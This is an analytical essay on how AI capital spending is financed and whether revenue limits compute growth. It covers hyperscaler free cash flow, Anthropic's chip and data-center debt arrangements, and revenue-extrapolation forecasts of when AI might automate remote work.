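Spending plans may still respond to sales. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. The two labs' annualized revenue more than tripled between January and August. More expensive chips may explain part of the increase in planned spending, and a few months of data can't show that revenue caused the rest.

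The gap is smaller if the modeler counts all cloud revenue. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives third-quarter cloud revenue of $46 billion for Amazon, $33 billion for Microsoft and $31 billion for Google. The total of $110 billion includes a great deal of computing unrelated to AI. The three companies' capital spending that quarter was about $175 billion, according to figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's share also paid for warehouses and other projects outside its cloud business.

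### Cash from other businesses

The big technology companies could spend ahead of AI revenue because they had profits from advertising, retail and software. A modeler can test whether those profits can keep up with the spending by calculating free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five companies would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. It fitted an exponential trend to each, using quarterly figures from regulatory filings for the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI only extended the trends and did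 not estimate how much extra cash the new data centers would earn.

The projection was about right for the group. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects from January to September and generated $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

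At Alphabet and Meta, spending overtook cash flow earlier than Epoch AI's trends implied:

| Company | When Epoch AI's trends crossed | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

A single quarter can be unrepresentative. Alphabet, for example, paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, although it would have been short of cash even without the fine. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies in the table still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September. That was 70% less than a year earlier. The total includes the last quarter of 2025 and excludes Oracle, which had already crossed by June.

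Profits from search advertising count as outside funding for AI, just as a bank loan does, so the industry was already breaking a strict reinvestment rule while these companies had plenty of cash. Managers can largely decide for themselves to spend advertising profits on data centers, but once those profits no longer cover the spending, managers have to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund the rest.

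The five companies first cut share buybacks, which fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over the nine months, Ehsan reports. Alphabet also raised about $85 billion by selling shares in June, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. In October, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first bond sale in US dollars since 2017, even though its operations still covered its spending. The credit rating agency S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027. S&P doesn't expect a recovery until about 2029, 王 reports.

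### Who pays for Anthropic's computers

Labs have much smaller profits to draw on, so they are a harder test of whether finance will limit AI. Lenders committed much of the nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's buildout in early 2026, before its revenue took off, as Epoch AI found. Anthropic didn't borrow this money itself:

| | AI chips | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
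| Borrower | A company set up to own the chips | Separate project companies at five sites |
| Source of repayment | Anthropic's five-year lease | Rent from Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic |
| Backing if payments stop | Broadcom, on $30 billion of the debt | Google, on terms that vary by site |

The company that owns the chips borrows from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks, to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. It has no other business, so lenders can see exactly what they are lending against. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt never gets far ahead of the hardware they could seize. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, then cover remaining losses on the debt it backs, up to a reported $29 billion.

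At Lake Mariner, one of the five data center sites, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack starts paying rent under a ten-year lease as each building opens. Google can pay missed rent and take over the lease, and in return it received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. The debt still costs 7.75% a year, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

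Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs' compute. A lab needs only a credible promise of future payments, and suppliers who profit from the sale will guarantee part of those payments. Lenders have used the same arrangement with several developers. Anthropic's revenue has grown substantially since then, which should make the next deals easier. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the chip financing to more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

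This is strong evidence against a strict reinvestment rule, but it shows less about what lenders think of labs. Lenders supplied only $4.5 billion of the chip debt without Broadcom's backing, which is about half of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. They might have lent more at a higher price, but most of the money depended on the credit of older companies with other sources of income.

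Those companies can't guarantee unlimited amounts. The first deal covers slightly more than one gigawatt. At the same price, the chips alone for 20 gigawatts would cost close to $700 billion, and suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion if they backed the same share. The Information already describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck, in an article introducing a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, who have an interest in the question because their companies need a lot of capital.

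### The Bank of England's warning

The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble is becoming more likely to spread across the financial system. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank expects large technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That would be over twice as much as in 2025 and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank expects AI businesses to need still more in 2027.

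Bonds are only part of the exposure. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Bank's estimate that six large companies have just over $4 trillion of debt and other commitments, including leases, purchase contracts and guarantees. The total is what they might have to pay, not a forecast of losses.

Anthropic's financing shows why circular arrangements are risky. Google designs the chips, owns part of Anthropic and guarantees the rent on Anthropic's data centers. If Anthropic failed because a rival had a better product, Google could probably afford to pay. Lenders should worry most about customers everywhere buying less AI. The guarantee would be weakest then, because Google would lose cloud sales and its Anthropic shares would lose value just when the payments came due.

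The Bank's warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, because lenders can be willing to finance AI today and stop all at once after bad news. The Bank also thinks that demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for AI companies even if lenders remained confident. For a timeline model, outside finance can therefore be plentiful for years and still be unreliable.

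### Reading investment as a forecast

The strongest case for treating investors as forward-looking is that companies would not spend this much unless they expected AI to earn it back. Wachter and Wachter use this argument to calculate how productive AI would have to be to justify the spending, assuming that the companies are, on the whole, not destroying value.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

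Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

where z is productivity, K is capital and α is 1/3. AI companies keep adding capital until one more dollar of it earns just enough to cover the 15% annual return that investors require and the 25% of its value that it loses each year. Solving for that point makes the best amount of capital proportional to z. If companies want 2.7 times as much AI capital, they must therefore believe that AI productivity has risen 2.7-fold.

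The size of this "boom" comes from four years of spending. In 2022, the five companies spent $155 billion. If that only replaced a quarter of their capital, they had $620 billion of it. Suppose the boom multiplies the capital they want by B. From 2024 to 2027, they have to pay for the expansion, for one year's wear on the old capital and for three years' wear on the larger amount:

620 × (B − 1) + 155 + 3 × 155 × B = 2,452

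The right side is their total capital spending over the four years, in billions of dollars. The solution is B ≈ 2.7.

Almost half of that total is an estimate for 2027, for which no company had given formal guidance. Stopping the calculation at 2026 gives a boom of about 2.0, so the result partly depends on spending that hasn't happened yet.

Wachter and Wachter then consider whether more booms of the same size will follow. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and again in 2030, which gives three scenarios:

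| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI investment per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

Only the first boom is based on the investment data. The 50% figure for the others was chosen because it represents maximum uncertainty, and the 4% annual chance of a boom after 2030 was inferred from share prices.

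Investment through 2027 therefore implies fairly modest expectations, consistent with the moderate scenario, in which AI remains a small part of the economy. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amodei's "country of geniuses" would require about three further booms, one more than in their singularity scenario. Investors who correctly foresaw full automation, as those in GATE do, would have reason to spend much more.

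The spending doesn't require investors to look very far ahead either. In the model, each dollar of AI capital has to earn 40 cents a year, so the roughly $1 trillion added by the boom has to earn about $420 billion. Generative AI was bringing in close to $200 billion a year by August 2026. Sales would have to more than double to cover that plus staff and other costs, but at recent growth rates they could do so within a year or two.

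Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as they were when they laid too much optical fiber in the late 1990s. Companies might also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. To check this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor, and still found booms ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. Cautious managers, by contrast, might invest less than their expectations justify.

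The timing of the spending is harder to explain as foresight. In the model, companies that recognized a 2.7-fold boom in 2024 and could raise money freely would spend about $1.2 trillion immediately and about $420 billion in each of the next three years. Actual spending started low and accelerated. Wachter and Wachter note that standard models of adjustment costs don't produce this pattern, and suggest that manufacturing lead times and power supply might explain it. Spending would also follow this pattern if investors waited for sales before supplying more money, but the model can't be used to test for this because it assumes that financing adjusts without friction.

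### What lenders and shareholders watch

Even if investors care only about the future, current revenue is some of the best evidence they have about it. The amount of outside money could then depend on revenue even though the money comes from elsewhere. Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said that the range of possible outcomes becomes very wide one or two years out, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported. That uncertainty is also why Amodei was cautious about ordering compute.

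Investors' reactions to the October 2026 earnings reports give some support to this view, most clearly in Meta's case. Its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations, but it raised the lower end of its spending plans, and its shares fell 7% (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Phillips argues that the AI boom depends on continued funding from capital markets.

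The other reactions are harder to interpret. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% in a day even though its cloud revenue had doubled. But its search business had grown more slowly than expected. Amazon fell about 7% after its revenue and earnings disappointed investors, while Microsoft rose about 4% after strong cloud growth. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this partly to AI spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

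A lower share price makes it harder to raise money. After a 13% fall, a company has to sell 15% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders owning less of the business. The prospect of a share sale can also lower the price. Meta's shares dropped 5% to 7% in June after a report that it might sell new ones, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026).

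Lenders have similar concerns. 王 reports that S&P is monitoring whether companies can make money from their AI investments, whether demand will last and whether companies are building too much. Contracts reassure lenders because they legally oblige customers to provide some of the future revenue. Microsoft has $677 billion of signed business that it hasn't yet recorded as revenue, though receiving that money depends on customers honoring their contracts.

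So far, none of this has forced companies to cut back. After the October reports, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta still planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Microsoft trimmed its plans by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Ehsan quotes a JPMorgan specialist saying that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow). Companies spread equipment costs over the life of the equipment when they calculate earnings, so they can report growing profits for some time after their cash has run short.

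Revenue probably governs outside finance over several years, but only loosely from one quarter to the next. Companies with large reserves can ignore unhappy shareholders for a while, and Anthropic's lenders committed money before the sales arrived. A modeler needs a rule that allows for both the long-term link and the short-term looseness.

### A spending ratio that moves with confidence

The illustration can include investors' confidence if the spending ratio changes over time:

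I(t) = s(t) × R(t − τ)

Spending is still a multiple of past revenue, but the multiple rises when investors are optimistic and falls when they are disappointed. One simple version is

s(t) = s₀ × (actual revenue / expected revenue)^θ

Here s₀ is the normal spending ratio, and θ measures how strongly investors react to surprises. When θ is 0, this is the original reinvestment rule.

Suppose s₀ is 2, and investors expect labs to earn $300 billion in revenue, but labs earn only $200 billion. With θ at 0, spending is $400 billion, a third less than the $600 billion investors had planned. With θ at 1, investors also add less to each dollar of revenue, so the ratio of spending to revenue falls by a third, to 1.33, and spending drops to $267 billion.

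Strong investor reactions to revenue can make the loop unstable. While expectations stay fixed, 1% more revenue raises spending by (1 + θ)%, which later raises revenue by β(1 + θ)%. With β at 0.5 and θ at 1, the second increase is as large as the first. Above that boundary, revenue gains could lead to ever larger gains, and shortfalls to ever larger shortfalls, until investors revised their expectations.

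The effect of confidence on the date is easier to calculate when the change in s is permanent. Effective compute in the illustration is efficiency times spending:

E(t) = e^(at) × s × R(t − τ)

where a is the growth rate of efficiency. Now move the whole path T years earlier, so that labs reach every level of effective compute, and therefore of revenue, T years sooner. At time t, the new path has the effective compute that the old one had at t + T:

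E_new(t) = E(t + T) = e^(a(t + T)) × s × R(t + T − τ)

= e^(at) × (s × e^(aT)) × R_new(t − τ)

The new path follows the same rule with a spending ratio that is e^(aT) times higher. Doubling the ratio means that e^(aT) = 2, so

T = ln 2 / a

With efficiency growing 4.2-fold a year, a is 1.44 and T is 0.48 years, or just under six months. β, the lag and the revenue ceiling do not appear in the result.

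When β is 0.5 and revenue is far below the ceiling, doubling the ratio doubles effective compute at first. The extra revenue then enlarges later budgets, until effective compute on any given date is four times what it would otherwise have been. But effective compute grows about 18-fold a year in this phase, so the fourfold increase puts it only half a year ahead.

The reference run gives almost the same result, although the higher ratio applies only after the start. With s at 2 instead of 1, revenue reaches half the ceiling at year 4.3 instead of 4.8, and 90% of the ceiling at year 6.4 instead of 6.9.

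The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Time gained by doubling the spending ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (cheaper computation, no better algorithms) | 2.1 years |
| 2-fold | 1 year |
| 4.2-fold (reference value) | 6 months |
| 14-fold (algorithms improve tenfold) | 3 months |

The derivation assumes that revenue depends only on effective compute. If customers would adopt AI faster each year even without better systems, the gain is smaller, because revenue would grow during the wait anyway. If adoption alone raised revenue 1.4-fold a year, a doubling would gain slightly less than five months while revenue was far below the ceiling. Like the illustration, the derivation also assumes unlimited chip supply at constant prices and outside money that nobody has to repay. Both simplifications make extra finance look more useful than it is.

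The $600 billion increase in capital spending since 2022 is about three times what generative AI was earning in August 2026. Limiting spending to revenue would cut this ratio from 3 to 1. As a rough estimate, a permanent cut of that size would delay the illustration's path by ln 3 / a, or about nine months. A five-year delay would require cutting the ratio by a factor of about 1,300.

Those delays are small only if efficiency improves at the same rate however much labs spend. If losing funding also stopped algorithmic progress, leaving only the 1.4-fold annual gain in computation per dollar, the same cut from 3 to 1 would cause a delay of more than three years, in addition to the delay from losing the better algorithms.

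## Published dates that rest on revenue or on running out of money

Several published forecasts date full automation by extending a revenue trend until AI earns about as much as the workers it would replace. Others assume that the money for compute stops growing and calculate how much that slows progress. None of them uses this year's revenue to set next year's budget, as a reinvestment rule would, although some of the forecasters describe that loop in words.

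### Extending Nvidia's revenue

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, forecasts when AI will be able to do all remote work, meaning the jobs people can do from home. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, first estimated what employers pay for this work:

- Workers receive about 60% of US GDP.
- Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
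- The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
- Most other countries have fewer such jobs, so Erdil lowered the total to $20 trillion.

The illustration's revenue ceiling comes from this estimate. The last adjustment is a judgment, but it hardly matters when revenue is growing fast. If revenue doubles every year, reaching $30 trillion takes only seven months longer than reaching $20 trillion.

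Erdil then extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, which reports its accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI labs. If that revenue roughly doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years, around 2032 or 2033. But since early 2023, Nvidia's annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take centuries, a forecast Erdil thought far too pessimistic.

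Erdil's preferred path lies between the two. The growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, whereas on a straight line it would fall by half. The main precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the next 25 years. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, or 2045, with a 30% chance that it would take only ten.

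The date depends heavily on the size of the slowdown. The table shows a simple calculation, not Erdil's, in which revenue starts at $110 billion and initially doubles in a year.

| Fall in the growth rate each time revenue doubles | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 19 |
| 30% | 38 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 260 |

From this starting point, a 20-year forecast fits a slowdown of 20% per doubling better than one of 30%, so Erdil's curve must start higher or grow faster at first. Erdil says the exact percentage affects the date but not the conclusion that full automation is decades away. The table only partly supports this, since a 10% slowdown gives 11 years.

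Erdil also reached 20 years without using revenue trends. AI would probably need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This estimate relies on a rough figure for the brain's computing power, and the $10 trillion is assumed, with no explanation of who would pay it.

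Nvidia's growth has sped up since then. It reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, up 62% from a year earlier, and $115.8 billion for the same quarter a year later, up 103%. In the latest quarter, annualized revenue rose by $78 billion, almost four times the $20 billion increase in Erdil's straight line.

The new data contradict the claim that growth was already slowing. If revenue kept growing 103% a year from its October 2026 level, it would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly ahead of Erdil's constant-growth path. But if growth slowed by 30% per doubling from now on, revenue would reach that level in about 2043, still close to Erdil's original median.

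A slowdown in revenue growth would be normal. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes figures from the investment firm ICONIQ showing that growth at fast-growing software companies falls by a third to a half for every doubling of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined growth has instead sped up since the start of 2024, while their revenue rose 50-fold.

Nvidia's revenue is also an odd measure for this purpose, because it is what companies spend on AI chips, not what customers pay for AI's work. By October 2026, Nvidia was selling $463 billion of products a year, more than twice the annual rate of generative AI revenue in August. Nvidia's sales can exceed AI revenue for as long as investors cover the difference, so a trend fitted to those years includes spending funded by investors.

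Erdil's date does not rely on a feedback loop. The essay describes one, in which a more productive economy reinvests its output in chips and other capital, but Erdil expects this to speed things up only after AI has automated much of the economy. Erdil doubts that AI research could accelerate earlier on its own, because experiments need compute as well as ideas. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will run ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles.

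### What each chip earns

Part of Erdil's case for slow growth is that AI revenue per chip had not risen. In early 2025 the world's data centers had computing power equivalent to a few million H100 chips, and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year. That is about $10,000 a year per chip, close to world output per person. Erdil found that this figure had stayed roughly constant since the release of ChatGPT even though the models had improved greatly, so all the growth in revenue had come from adding chips.

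The cost of computing power is a serious problem for a reinvestment rule. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center in mid-2026 cost about $35 billion and had the computing power of 700,000 H100s, which is about $50,000 per H100. If a chip earns $10,000 a year and its owner spends all of it on more chips at that price, the stock grows by only 20% a year, before paying for electricity and staff. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so most of the money had to come from sources other than revenue.

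Revenue per chip can stay flat even when customers spend more because AI has improved. With the illustration's revenue elasticity of 0.5, it stays flat whenever algorithms improve as fast as labs add chips.

Erdil's pattern held up well through 2025. OpenAI's annualized revenue per H100 equivalent fell from about $19,000 at the end of 2023 to about $12,000 two years later. The later figure uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's stock of chips in January 2026. If that stock kept growing about threefold a year, generative AI was earning roughly $7,000 per H100 equivalent by August. This understates what AI companies' own chips earn, because many of the other chips in the world's stock are used to rank posts and choose advertisements.

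The leading labs broke the pattern in 2026, when the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualized rate of 7.5-fold while their compute grew about fourfold. Each unit of compute therefore brought in almost twice as much revenue as a year before. Erdil had expected no dramatic increase in revenue per unit of compute before AI automated the economy, and thought it was quite possible that it would fall by 2030. A shortage of compute and the sudden popularity of coding agents could explain much of the rise, in which case it may not last. If it does last, labs can pay for far more of their own growth than Erdil's figures implied.

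### A shorter extrapolation from the labs' own sales

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied to Erdil that a more natural extrapolation puts full automation of remote work in late 2029. AI companies were earning around $20 billion a year and tripling their revenue annually. Greenblatt assumed they might collect only 10% of the value they create, so $20 trillion of remote work would correspond to $2 trillion of revenue. At that rate, revenue would take a little over four years to grow the required 100-fold.

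The two forecasts differ in growth rate and in how much revenue AI companies must reach. If the companies had to collect the full $20 trillion, they would take 6.3 years at Greenblatt's growth rate, close to Erdil's seven or eight. Assuming that sellers keep a tenth of the value therefore shortens Greenblatt's forecast by about two years.

The same change has a similar effect in the illustration, where cutting the revenue ceiling from $20 trillion to $2 trillion moves the date when revenue reaches half the ceiling from year 4.8 to year 3.0. With the lower ceiling, today's $0.1 trillion of revenue implies that AI already does 5% of the work in the pool, not 0.5%. Nobody has measured the share of value that AI sellers keep, and that share could change as competition pushes prices down.

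Greenblatt also estimated when AI would account for 20% of US GDP, or about $6 trillion. Greenblatt put the required worldwide AI revenue at $600 billion a year, reached in early or mid-2029. With half of that revenue coming from the US, and revenue again equal to 10% of the value AI produces, $600 billion corresponds to only $3 trillion of value in the US. The milestone would therefore require $1.2 trillion a year, which adds about eight months if revenue triples each year.

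Both calculations extend a trend, a method Greenblatt had little confidence in. Growth could slow if chip factories run out of spare capacity around 2029, investment dries up, or AI saturates a small number of industries. But AI revenue grows largely because the technology keeps improving, so it might not slow the way revenue from a maturing product usually does. Greenblatt put about a 30% chance on growth staying exponential or faster until revenue reaches $2 trillion.

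Revenue has since grown faster than this trend. Tripling every year from $20 billion in April 2025 gives about $86 billion in August 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by then. If their combined revenue kept tripling annually, it would pass $2 trillion in spring 2029. Greenblatt's forecast has also moved earlier, though because of AI capabilities rather than revenue. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt roughly doubled the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

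The extrapolation by You and Bye is even simpler. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, around 2032. They say this is not a reasonable forecast and use it only to show that growth must either slow or transform the economy. They describe the reinvestment loop but leave it out of their calculation.

### Why forecasters give revenue limited weight

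Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes the *AI Futures Model*, have debated how much to trust such extrapolations. One of them extrapolated AI revenue until it made up most of the world economy and got a date in the early 2030s. They trusted this method less than their model, partly because extrapolating Nvidia's revenue gives a different date from extrapolating OpenAI's.

A constant growth rate is also a poor default, since successful startups usually slow down a lot as they get bigger. Their record isn't a better guide, because no startup has grown to the size of the world economy, and a forecaster who relied on that record would conclude that AI companies never will. Predicting how far AI companies will depart from it requires considering what AI will be able to do, so extrapolating revenue no longer avoids the need to forecast capabilities.

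The group later used revenue in a way that partly answers these objections. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relate the leading lab's revenue to AI capability instead of to the date. They found that annualized revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolate from this relationship to estimate revenue when AI becomes an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

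If data center growth slows in their model, capability and revenue both rise more slowly, an effect that a simple revenue trend would miss. But they note that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a lab devotes to serving customers, neither of which the fitted curve includes. They allowed for this by assuming revenue currently grows 5- to 7-fold a year, even though Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year for several years.

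They set the capability needed for an Automated Coder in three ways, one of which uses revenue. The other two use the length of coding tasks AI can complete and how much AI speeds up human programmers. They give most weight to the speedup because it is clearer what value would correspond to the milestone. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

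In this model, AI research feeds back into itself, but revenue doesn't buy the leading lab more compute, because the forecasters set the path of compute in advance. Higher revenue changes their estimate of how close AI is to the milestone. Halstead notes that the compute path they used dated from December 2025 and was lower than Halstead now expected.

### If funding stops growing after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) examines what happens if AI funding reaches a limit before AI becomes a transformative commercial success. It starts from the computing power of the largest training systems rather than from revenue. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026. Computing power would therefore grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

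Most of this growth came from higher spending. A leading training system cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov estimated $22–28 billion for the 2026 system. If costs kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably could not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then.

If spending stays flat after 2028, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. From 2022 to 2028 it would have grown about 3.55-fold a year, or 2,000-fold in total. Another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take about 22 years, until roughly 2050. That date is for an amount of compute, not for full automation, and Nesov doesn't claim that AI would need that much.

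A commenter objected that chip production would keep growing even in a slowdown. Nesov then compared the largest technology companies' spending with that of the dot-com boom, when the biggest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. By 2025, these companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If AI spending also tripled in the decades after its own boom, and a company put two years of spending into one training system, that system could cost $840 billion instead of $140 billion. This would bring the date forward to about 2045, with spending growing about 10% a year and compute about 55%.

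Other comments gave reasons the date could be earlier or later. Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, but Nesov calculated that even removing 60% of a system's cost would save less than three years. Chipmakers with less revenue to spend on research might improve chips more slowly, which would delay the date. One commenter expected progress to slow visibly only two or three years after compute growth did, because labs would still be learning to use the chips they already had.

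The timing of the limit matters at least as much as these corrections. If funding kept growing on trend for two more years, until 2030, and then stopped growing, the original calculation would give about 2045 instead of 2050, because the extra spending would save more than five years of waiting for cheaper chips.

By late 2026, Nesov's limit looks too low or too early. Epoch AI's $35 billion figure for the largest data center is already above Nesov's range for 2026, although the site has less computing power than Nesov expected at Abilene. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending would rise in two years from close to $40 billion a year to more than $600 billion a year. The chip financing that Broadcom and its partners want to arrange for Anthropic through 2028 would total almost $700 billion. That money would pay for many sites, and much of the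 compute would serve customers, but the total is close to the $770 billion that Nesov thought unlikely even in 2030.

These are plans and trends, and a loss of confidence could end them. Nesov's argument also applies only if AI disappoints commercially, which it has not done so far. In the comments, Nesov suggested that a product mildly useful to everyone might bring one company about $100 billion a year, while much more capable AI could compete for tens of trillions of dollars in wages. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already about $81 billion in October 2026. If it goes well past $100 billion, the limit Nesov suggested for a mildly useful product no longer applies.

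Nesov's scenario extends a trend and stops it at a chosen date, without making spending depend on revenue. A commenter came closer to a reinvestment rule by pointing out that nobody can reliably measure the eventual market for AI, but investors can see what last year's investment earned before they fund the next round. Forecasts of investment should therefore start with forecasts of revenue.

### How slower compute delays longer tasks

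Nesov's scenario gives a date for an amount of compute but not for what AI could do with it. Whitfill and colleagues supply that missing step for software tasks. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − b) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a given reliability. C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute. The second makes algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, while b captures how much harder new ideas become to find. (The paper writes b as β, which stands for revenue elasticity in the illustration.)

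After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/b times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth in Y = m × (1 + λ/b) × growth in compute

where m is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for m and 0.95 for λ/b, so 1% more compute eventually raises the time horizon by about 0.9%. Slightly more than half of that comes directly from training compute, and the rest comes from better algorithms.

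Whitfill and colleagues tested whether m is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate across both families and several benchmarks, over about four orders of magnitude. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the time horizon leveled off slightly at the top of that range.

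The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections through 2030, as The Information reported them in September 2025, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

The delay is longer for harder milestones. If compute growth fell to a quarter of its old rate in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2032, and one due in 2030 would arrive in 2036. This is why month-long tasks are delayed by four years at 50% reliability but by seven years at 80%. If the leveling off in the Llama and Qwen data continues, the delays grow, and the one for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

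Neither milestone is full automation. METR (2026), which measures time horizons, warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

If progress in algorithms depends on compute, only cheaper chips can make up for missing money under a reinvestment rule. Cutting the illustration's spending ratio from 3 to 1 then causes a delay of more than three years, compared with about nine months without that dependence.

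Whitfill and colleagues tested a version in which human researchers also contribute. Halving compute growth then cuts time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year. AI could add research labor much faster than hiring does. If the effective number of researchers tripled every year, the same formula gives a cut of less than 40%. Whitfill and colleagues rule out a larger effect from AI labor by assuming that AI researchers can't sustain rapid progress without more compute.

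Evidence from 2026 suggests that this assumption is too strong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the speedup, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. The size of the speedup is uncertain, and alternative assumptions about test difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate.

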